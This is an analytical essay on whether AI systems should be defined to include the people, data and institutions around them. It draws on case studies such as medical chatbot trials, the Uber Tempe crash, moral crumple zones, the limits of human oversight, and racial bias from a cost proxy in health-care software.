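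Seaver's advice to look for a bigger loop will also always turn up a human, because people made every machine. People decided how many seconds a day a wristwatch may lose, but few would call those people parts of the watch. Seaver makes a good case that human decisions explain how a recommender behaves and why it changes. Showing that Brad is a component would also require a reason to draw the system's boundary so that it includes him.

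### One word for many technologies

Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, raises a more basic objection to treating AI as a single thing at all. Companies that sell AI and critics who warn against it both assume there is one object to argue about, so even a fierce controversy can strengthen that belief. Suchman wants critics to look instead at particular techniques, where people use them and what the techniques do there, but doesn't deny that the techniques exist or that they are spreading.

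Downes, who writes about learning and technology, quotes Suchman's charge that the term "AI" works through "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". Journalists, officials and members of the public who aren't sure what AI refers to assume that somebody else knows. The vagueness is evident in Bender's (2026) list of technologies called AI, which includes programs that predict the shape of proteins, choose chess moves, translate, recommend products and match photographs of the same person.

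Others have found similar problems with the language around AI. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, argue that terms such as "hallucination" and "agent" carry both a narrow technical meaning and a humanlike one. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, examine statements by influential technology commentators and find that these statements attribute agency to AI while obscuring the people who develop it.

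Suchman's objection applies to sociotechnical definitions too. Adding people and data to "the AI system" doesn't show that a spam filter and a protein predictor have enough in common to share a name. Lawmakers can't fully follow Suchman's advice to be specific, because a statute that listed individual techniques would soon be out of date. But an assessor can follow it by writing "a program that ranks housing applicants by predicted rent arrears", which tells a reader much more than "an AI system used in housing".

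### A voice assistant from mine to dump

In *Anatomy of an AI System*, Crawford and Joler (2018) map the production, use and disposal of one product, the Amazon Echo, a small speaker that answers questions and controls household devices. The map runs from mines through smelters, component makers, assembly plants and shipping to the home, and ends at waste dumps. It also includes the low-paid workers who label training data.

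The speaker's owner appears on the map in several roles. She is a consumer because she bought the device, and a resource because Amazon keeps and analyses her voice commands. Crawford and Joler also call her a worker because she signals to Amazon that an answer failed when she repeats or rewords her question.

The map shows the kinds of places and work that such a device depends on, but it can't establish where the materials in any one Echo came from. Much of the early part concerns lithium from the salt flats of Bolivia, for example, but the speaker plugs into the wall, and the lithium matters for a separate battery base. Crawford and Joler also calculate that a child mining cobalt for a dollar a day would need over 700,000 years to earn what Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, made in one day of early 2018. The gap would be enormous on any measure, but this calculation compares a wage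 with an estimated rise in a fortune held largely in shares, rather than with pay.

Most of what the map shows doesn't affect whether the assistant turns on the right light. The people who label recordings and the owner who rewords her question affect how well it understands speech, but the miner's working conditions don't. The miners matter to the separate question of who bears the burdens of making a cheap and convenient device.

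### A definition that includes people

In *AI Thinking*, Newman-Griffis (2024) defines an AI system as including both the software and the "people, data, and processes which motivate and make use of AI computation". Newman-Griffis credits critical data studies for this wider view and contrasts it with definitions that cover only the technical parts, which are common in areas such as industrial practice and international policy.

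The qualifier "in many cases" is sensible because the contrast has exceptions. The current OECD and EU definitions fit it well, but in the OECD's 2019 diagram a person could be a sensor or an actuator. Kudina and van de Poel point to another exception, a joint EU–US glossary that describes AI as a sociotechnical system made up of "diverse social, political, economic, cultural and technological factors".

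Newman-Griffis connects the disagreement to three ways of picturing AI. Computer scientists often picture it as a line from existing data to results. People who use AI in fields such as healthcare and finance often picture it as a cycle in which they collect data, analyse them and act on the results, which produces new data. Social scientists and humanities scholars more often picture it as a set of relationships among the people and purposes behind the technology. Newman-Griffis's own definition is closest to this relational picture, but Newman-Griffis treats all three as necessary and denies that they compete.

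The line, the cycle and the relationships can all describe the same AI system without contradicting each other. In the invented hospital from earlier, the line covers the alarm's detection rate, the cycle adds the nurse whose response creates new records, and the relationships include the hospital's reasons for buying the alarm. They conflict when used as definitions, because a contract that makes someone responsible for "the AI system" can't both include the nurse and leave her out.

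The definition also leaves a gap, because it includes only the people and processes that motivate AI or make use of it. Workers who label pictures for a distant company do neither, and neither do people whom the software wrongly accuses of fraud. Newman-Griffis probably doesn't mean to exclude the labellers, since the paper stresses how the production of data shapes what AI does, but a court that read the definition literally might exclude them.

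This thinking is now part of practical evaluation too. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) includes a map of automated property valuation that connects the software with people, the structure of the industry and the valuation reports, and applies that map to the Zestimate, a home value estimate.

### What a system needs in order to work

Philosophers of technology at Delft University of Technology include people in a more limited way. In *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) propose that a system contains whatever is necessary for its intended function and can also be designed. In their aviation example, an aeroplane's tyre does its job without anyone operating it, the plane needs a pilot, and civil aviation as a whole also needs air traffic controllers, maintenance staff, licences and regulations.

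One argument for sociotechnical definitions uses the example of civil aviation. Counting only the hardware leaves runways, luggage belts, planes and booking computers, and it is hard to name any technical relation that makes these a single system. People and rules connect them. This is a good argument for large systems, but it doesn't show that software definitions are incoherent. A chatbot's model, filters and interface exchange signals directly, so they form a system even without the staff. The argument is more persuasive for a welfare agency, where caseworkers may be the only connection between a fraud score and a decision to stop someone's payments.

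Kroes and colleagues distinguish the roles that people can have in a system. They count a pilot as a component of the transport system because she performs a function within it, which an autopilot could in principle take over. They don't count a passenger, who uses the system and whom it would be absurd to replace with an "auto-passenger". They also exclude designers who draw up specifications from outside, but they include people who redesign a large system while operating it.

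Brad is difficult to classify under this rule because the answer depends on the function of Whisper's software, which the code doesn't determine. If the function is to play music similar to a given song, the software can do that while Brad is asleep, and he is a designer outside the system. If the function is to keep listeners satisfied as new music appears and tastes change, his listening and adjusting are part of how the system works.

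Kudina and van de Poel build on this account. They start with three components: technologies, human agents and institutions. By institutions they mean rules set by law or habit, not organisations. For AI, van de Poel adds artificial agents and technical norms. Artificial agents are programs that adapt to their surroundings on their own but have no intentions. Technical norms are rules that govern how these programs interact with one another and with other technology.

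In an agency that looks for welfare fraud, the technologies would include the computers and databases, and the human agents would include the caseworkers. A program that revises its scores as new cases come in is an artificial agent. Benefit law and the agency's policy on overriding a score are institutions. A technical norm might be a coded rule that stops the payment software from acting on a score until a caseworker confirms it.

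Separating the two kinds of rule is useful in practice. A caseworker can ignore the policy on overriding scores, misunderstand it or break it for a good reason, whereas the payment software follows its coded rule unless somebody changes the code or the software malfunctions. If an agency turns the policy into code, decisions become more consistent, but caseworkers can no longer make exceptions.

The category of artificial agents fits some AI systems better than others. A program whose parameters stay fixed after release doesn't learn from its surroundings, so on a strict reading it is an ordinary technology. The EU's definition of an AI system can still cover it.

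### A shared function or relations of power

Both groups of researchers place people inside the system, but they define a system differently. For the Delft philosophers, a system has a function, and its components are the things that contribute to that function. Kitchin and Lauriault, and Crawford and Joler, describe changing relations among people, money, rules and machines, and ask who gains power or profit from them. A data assemblage is organised around producing data, but relations of this kind have no natural boundary.

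They also differ on whether people and machines count as the same kind of component. Kroes and colleagues criticise studies of technology that treat both as similar points in a "seamless web" or network. An engineer can explain a failed part through physical causes, but has to explain an operator's behaviour through habits, rules or reasons. The two kinds of explanation call for different remedies. An engineer can replace a worn tyre, but a pilot who ignores a warning may need training, a clearer warning or fewer hours on duty. Treating the tyre and the pilot alike makes this difference harder to see.

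The functional account works when everyone agrees on what a system is for, but in large systems people often disagree, as Kroes and colleagues acknowledge. A minister may say that a welfare agency's software exists to save public money, while a claimant thinks it should help the agency pay each person the right amount. The minister would then see an appeals office that restores payments as a cost to the system, but the claimant would see it as one of the system's most important parts. Whoever defines the function therefore also decides who counts as a component, and critical data studies examines this sort of power.

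The functional account is still the better starting point for a definition, because it gives a reason to leave things out. The data assemblage is more useful earlier, when nobody yet knows where the problem is or whose idea of the function has prevailed.

### Whether the wider system ever ends

Critics often complain that sociotechnical definitions set no limit on what counts as part of a system. Crawford and Joler concede that a full accounting of the Echo's costs is "almost impossible". The chip maker Intel, which had more than 19,000 suppliers in over 100 countries, needed more than four years to understand its own supply line well enough to keep Congolese tantalum, a metal used in electronics, out of its microprocessors. Kitchin and Lauriault's assemblages also overlap, since governments alone have thousands of interacting data systems. If everything that influences a hospital alarm is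 a component, then calling the nurse a component doesn't distinguish her from any other influence on the alarm.

One reply is that software has no natural boundary either. A chatbot runs on an operating system, uses code written by other developers and depends on chips that contain their own programs. Kroes and colleagues note that an aeroplane is a single object to someone planning an airline but an extremely complex system to the people who design it. Software definitions therefore also require someone to decide what to include, though that decision is easier to check because a company can list what it shipped.

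A better reply uses the functional rule, though that rule alone would include a great deal. Kroes and colleagues write that modern aviation couldn't function without banks and insurance companies, which would seem to make a bank part of an airline's transport system. They later add a narrower condition, under which rules belong to the system insofar as someone introduced them specifically to keep it working. This condition includes pilot licensing but not general banking law. For the Echo, it would include Amazon's procedures for maintaining its servers but not mining law. Assessors also have practical rules for where to set a system's boundary.

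Crawford and Joler could instead answer that they set out to show the scale of what lies behind a simple device, and that if even Intel struggles to trace its materials, the lack of an obvious end to their map is one of their findings. That is a fair defence of the map as research, but it doesn't make it usable as a definition.

Convenience is also a poor basis for drawing a system's boundary. Kroes and colleagues warn that practical reasons for choosing a particular boundary often come from the existing division of labour, which may itself be the problem. A software company will naturally draw the boundary around its product and a hospital around its wards, so a failure in the handover between them falls outside both systems.

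### People as components

Another objection is that calling a nurse or a caseworker a "component" treats her as equivalent to a piece of equipment. The historian Thomas Hughes, whom Kroes and colleagues quote, had a partial answer: engineers, managers and workers are components of a large technical system but not artefacts in it, because they remain free to act. KIVI's *Sociotechnical systems*, the summary of a talk by the Delft philosopher Maarten Franssen, adds that an organisation can design a role and train someone for it but can't design the person, who usually has several roles at once and is never identical to any of them. Engineers even rely on this when they keep a human operator as a safeguard against technical failure.

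On this view, the component is the work of answering the alarm, and the nurse is the person who does it. Defining the component this way avoids insulting the nurse, though managers can still treat people as interchangeable parts. Leaving workers out of the definition doesn't protect them either. Seaver draws attention to the underpaid people who label images or remove obscene posts for services that look automatic, and a software-only definition makes them easier to forget.

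The more serious worry concerns people who neither operate a system nor use it. When an agency uses a system and wrongly accuses a claimant of fraud, the agency is the user, and the functional account places the claimant in the system's environment. Being outside the system doesn't make her less important. The neighbours of a chemical plant aren't parts of it either, but their safety is one of the main reasons for inspecting it. An assessment therefore has to name the people affected as well as examine the system's components. A data assemblage includes citizens, but only as one entry among many, and listing them doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask what happened to them.

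It helps to classify roles rather than whole persons. Kroes and colleagues note that someone who drives her own car is part of the transport system as its driver but not as its user. Similarly, a claimant who appeals and sends in missing payslips helps correct the agency's records, and that work can count as part of the system. Her interest in not being falsely accused is a reason to assess the system, whether or not she appeals.

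## The people who operate and use the system

A person usually has to act on an AI system's output before it has any effect. An operator runs or supervises the software as part of her job, while a user consults it for her own purposes. The Delft philosophers count a pilot as a component of air transport and a passenger as a user, but someone who asks a chatbot about her symptoms is harder to classify. The chatbot serves her, but she also does part of the work by supplying the facts and deciding what to do with the answer.

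### From a question to an action

A man who wakes at night with chest pain might ask a chatbot whether he needs an ambulance. He first has to decide what to tell it. If he doesn't know that pain spreading to the arm is a warning sign, he may leave it out, and the chatbot may not prompt him for it the way a doctor would.

The model then gives an answer, which may be wrong, or correct but too vague to help, such as a list of six possible causes in no particular order.

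Next, the man has to interpret the answer, and he may settle on "muscle strain" because it is the least frightening item on the list. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests how hard it is for readers to judge such answers. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated the replies of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians rated the three products clearly differently, but the laypeople liked them all about equally. The more accurate and complete the physicians considered a ChatGPT answer, the harder the laypeople tended to find it to understand. This is weak evidence, because ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 are too few to represent the public.

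The operator accepts the system's advice or overrides it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People also sometimes reject good advice because they distrust the machine.

Finally, he has to act, and he can still fail if he decides to call an ambulance but waits until morning. In the hypothetical hospital described earlier, the nurses responded too late to 40% of correct alarms.

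If each of these five steps goes right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence goes right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice the steps aren't independent, since a chatbot can make up for a poor first message by asking a good follow-up question.

Loss of skill takes longer to develop. People who rely on software get less practice at the task, so they may become worse at noticing the software's mistakes and at working without it.

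### A medical chatbot and the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested most of this sequence in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a preprint from April 2025. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind behind a chatbot.) They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

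| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | about 95% | about 56% |
| People using the same models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people using a model did no better than the control group on either question. The models had the medical knowledge, so most of it must have been lost in the exchange. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from non-experts. But the model named at least one relevant condition in most of the conversations, and participants often left it out of their final answer, so they also lost information while reading and choosing.

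The 95% figure overstates how well the models did. A patient needs to know what to do more than what the illness is called, and the models alone were right about what to do only a little over half the time. The gap between models and people was also much smaller on that question, at about 12 percentage points instead of 60.

The participants were acting out a scenario, not seeking help for a real illness. Someone with real chest pain knows more about it than a written scenario can include and has a stronger reason to ask again if the answer is unclear, but may also be too frightened to describe it well. We therefore can't infer from the study how large the gap would be among real patients. The study does show that a score for the model alone can't replace a test with people, because the model tested alone was given a description in which a doctor had already written down everything relevant.

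### Newer models and better questions

Newer models have more medical knowledge, but they still lack information that the patient has. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 171 patient questions. The researchers explicitly told the models not to guess at a patient's condition that they couldn't observe, but to ask for clarification or describe what to look for. On average, 47.5% of responses still contained at least one error. Even the best combination of model and background information had an error rate of 28.1%.

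Models can also leave out important questions. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined failed diagnoses in multi-turn conversations. In 30% of them, the model's replies never included the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless when lying down. In another 40%, the model had enough evidence but kept giving hedged answers or suggesting general tests. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so the percentages are less informative than the types of failure.

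A dispute over a commercial product shows how much the form of the question matters. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. It reported that the product understated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replied that this figure pooled 16 variants of each scenario, and that on the reference versions the product had missed one emergency out of four. Six other frontier models gave an acceptable answer to 81.8% of the same prompts.

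The reply also found that, when the prompts were rephrased more naturally, the models made 110 errors on versions with objective findings and 197 on versions with only symptoms. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 82.5% with the findings and 65.8% without them. People who ask a chatbot from home rarely have laboratory results, so a test that includes such results will overstate how well the product works for them. Neither study involved real users, so both measured the models' answers and not what people did with them.

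Breda and colleagues tried to improve the exchange by having the AI lead it. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of a symptom checker built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the basic version, the user guided the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four asked for more information, using either the standard questions doctors learn or questions the model generated. These versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the basic one. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own, a difference that was not statistically significant.

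The comparison counted an answer as accurate if the correct diagnosis was among the model's top five. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and the study relied on these self-reports. The AI's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, but those clinicians couldn't examine the patient or ask their own questions. The result is encouraging about the first step, where people leave out important facts, but it provides little evidence about whether they then made better decisions, the step where Bean and colleagues' participants lost much of what the models had told them.

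### When people and AI do better together

Researchers compare human-AI combinations with two baselines. "Augmentation" means that people do better with AI than without it. "Synergy" means that the combination does better than both the people alone and the AI alone. A hospital that checks only for augmentation may buy software that improves its doctors' decisions and never learn that the software would have done better by itself.

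In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

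| Comparison in the 2024 analysis | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks where people chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks where people created content | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

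Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the last two rows. The AI alone was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with AI. The AI was also right 73% of the time at identifying birds, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software, which fits these results.

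Most of these experiments predate the current kind of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, which the same researchers published in October 2026 (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers generative AI and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

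The new analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. In over 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, by contrast, a person received the AI's suggestion and made the final decision. Dividing the work looks promising, but the experiments that did so may have differed in other ways that could explain the better results.

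*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial from 2026 in which 68 students diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Students with a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students probably know better than the general public which details to give a model and how to read its reply. That may explain why they benefited when Bean and colleagues' participants didn't, though the cases and models also differed.

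### Polish endoscopists without their AI

AI assistance may leave people less able to work without it, even if it improves their decisions while they use it. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced AI that points out adenomas.

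*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the 2025 study for the American College of Gastroenterology. The study looked only at examinations done without AI. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

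The Hospitalist describes a retrospective, observational study that compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after. Once the centres had the AI, they randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, which makes it less likely that doctors saved it for difficult patients. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to be exposed to AI, and all four centres introduced it, so there was no similar group without AI for comparison. The doctors might have become busier, or the patients might have changed in ways that the adjustment for age and sex missed.

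It's also unclear from the data whether the doctors lost ability or paid less attention. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. The researchers suggest that clinicians may become less motivated and focused when they work without AI. If so, their performance might recover fairly quickly, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

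### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an almost second-by-second account of the car and the operator.

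| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle"; predicted path isn't in the car's way | Looking down |
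| 1.5 | Classification returns to "other"; the software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification returns to "bicycle"; it is too late to steer around her, and a one-second pause in braking begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | The pause ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The operator's steering switches the software off | Turns the wheel |

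The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The software had tracked her for more than five seconds, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, since it trained its operators to watch for them.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time to avoid the crash.

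Several company decisions made the outcome depend on her. Engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and the car gave the operator no warning when the pause began. They had capped automatic braking at 0.71 *g* (*g* is the acceleration due to gravity), although the car could manage about 0.92 *g* on that road. If braking within the cap couldn't prevent a crash, the software wouldn't brake hard even to reduce the impact.

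Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably somewhat overstates how well Volvo's system would have worked.

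About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage. It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The investigators linked the operator's behaviour to automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Her complacency differs slightly from automation bias, which is accepting a wrong answer from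 the software, because she had stopped checking what the software was doing.

Complacency only partly explains her behavior, because she put the phone in place before setting off and the show streamed throughout the trip. That looks more like a deliberate breach of the rules than a gradual loss of attention. But a company that has one person watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should expect some operators to break the rules. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators violating its phone policy.

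### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can play a similar role. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

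Elish's clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank that operators used to infer it remained full. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks instead of shutting down the reactor. The operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on false information because of other people's decisions.

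Elish opens the article with the Uber crash, though it fits the concept less neatly. The operator in Tempe had a clear view of the road and a working brake, so she had much more control than the staff at Three Mile Island, and it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But the concept does describe well the risk that only she is blamed. In 2019, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The engineers who chose the braking pause and the managers who removed the second operator faced no criminal penalty.

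Calling an operator a moral crumple zone shouldn't automatically excuse her either. The claim requires evidence that she lacked the information, time or authority to prevent the harm, or that someone else gave her a job that people can't do reliably. The strongest argument in the Tempe case is that the job was unreasonable, since the NTSB found that research consistently shows people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

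### Whether a human overseer makes a system safe

Some laws require human oversight of certain AI systems, and companies often mention a "human in the loop" to reassure customers. A reviewer can correct wrong outputs, but she can also overturn correct ones. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that she corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

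*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose a hypothetical reviewer corrects 40% of a model's wrong outputs and spoils 3% of its correct ones. If the model is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 80 errors and adds 24, leaving 144. If a better model is wrong in 50 cases, she corrects 20 and adds about 28, so the total rises to about 58. Her review reduces errors with the weaker model but increases them with the stronger one, which resembles the pattern in the 2024 analysis.

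Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If a missed illness does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary test, a reviewer who corrects 20 missed illnesses and orders 28 unnecessary tests prevents far more harm than she causes. The formula also assumes that her performance stays the same as the model improves. That is optimistic, because people watch less closely when failures are rare.

An overseer can do little if she lacks information or time. The staff at Three Mile Island had no gauge for the information they most needed, and the Uber software left its operator about a second to react. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that alert the operators and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also switched Volvo's emergency braking back on and removed the one-second pause.

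An assessor therefore learns very little about a system's safety from being told that a human oversees it. Overseers can still help. Someone watching the road in Tempe would probably have prevented the crash, and people helped by AI identified more birds correctly than either people or the AI could alone. Before the organisation relies on an overseer during rollout, the assessor needs to know how often she catches real failures, preferably from a test that includes some.

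### Systems with fewer people in them

A defender of the software definition could object that people are a temporary part of these systems. As software becomes more autonomous, it can gather information, choose an action and carry it out without anyone reading the output. The list of human components could therefore become much shorter within a few years.

The evidence gives this objection some support, since keeping people in every step for its own sake can do harm. Breda and colleagues got better diagnoses when they no longer relied on the user to steer the conversation. Machines should probably handle emergency braking too, since a person who has just looked up can't do much in 1.2 seconds. In experiments where the AI alone did better than the person alone, giving the person the final say usually lowered performance.

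However, researchers in these experiments gave the "AI alone" a prepared task with a known right answer and all the necessary data. A medical consultation still needs the patient, because only the patient knows where it hurts. Removing an operator also shifts some decisions earlier instead of eliminating them. When Uber's engineers capped the car's braking and added the pause, they decided in advance how the car would respond to every emergency, including ones they hadn't imagined.

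Partial autonomy can be the hardest arrangement for the people who still have a role. The Uber software did all the driving in ordinary conditions and left the operator to handle rare emergencies, with little to do in between and almost no time to react when one came. She would have stayed busy driving a car with no automation, and a fully capable car wouldn't have needed an operator. Since any software update can change how much of the work is automated, an assessor who listed the operator's tasks last year may have to list them again.

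## The data and the people who produce it

Operators and users deal with a finished product. Earlier, other people decided what to record, which examples to keep and what the right answer was. Some of them work for the company that sells the software, but many don't, and some have never heard of it.

### From a measurement to a new record

Suppose a company builds software that looks for an eye disease in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. People make decisions at every stage, but an inspector who receives only the finished software can see some of those decisions much better than others.

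| Stage | Who decides | What the inspector can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | The company and its customers choose one disease | The name of the disease, but not the alternatives they rejected |
| Recording | Clinic staff choose whom to photograph and with which camera | Nothing about people who never came to a clinic |
| Labelling | Eye doctors judge which photographs show the disease | Nothing about cases where the doctors disagreed |
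| Cleaning | Engineers discard blurred photographs | At most the cleaning code, not the discarded photographs |
| Training | Engineers choose the model and which errors to penalise most | Almost everything: code, settings and parameters |
| Use | Managers choose whom to screen; nurses choose whom to refer | Logs of photographs and scores, but not what happened to the patients |
| New records | Specialists diagnose the patients whom nurses refer | The new diagnoses, but not the cases the software missed |

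Patients whom the software clears usually go home without seeing a specialist, so nobody records the cases it missed. If the company trains the next version on the clinic's records, that version will learn from data that make the software look more accurate than it was.

An inspector who also obtains the stored photographs and labels can find out more, such as whether older patients are missing, but she still won't know why engineers threw some photographs out. *The Principles of Data-Centric AI* (Jarrahi, Memariani and Guha, 2022) lists questions that people settle in this work, sometimes without writing down the answers: what counts as data, which examples are outliers, and what counts as "ground truth", the answer that developers treat as correct. It also warns that data scientists may choose a dataset because it is easy to obtain and clean.

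Test data depend on similar work. In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) studied how computer vision researchers built a benchmark, a shared dataset for comparing models. The benchmark's standards held only because people did a lot of less visible work to keep everyone's efforts aligned.

### Cost as a proxy for illness

A proxy is a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a proxy in commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

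The software took a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments and costs but not race, and predicted what the patient would cost the following year. The health system treated that prediction as a measure of need. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker.

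The software nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. A Black patient could therefore get the same score as a healthier White patient.

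To estimate how this affected the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap was, but it probably overstates what better software could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses and real software has to predict them.

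A second experiment is more informative about the remedy. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their target, the quantity that a model learns to predict. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
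| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, and therefore less useful to a health system that mainly wanted to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

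Doctors made the enrolment decisions for most of the patients under consideration, but they corrected very little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Picking those with the most predicted illness at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

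### Code, data or health system

The code worked as its designers specified, and no bug explained the gap. The claims data were also accurate in the ordinary sense, since they recorded what insurers had spent.

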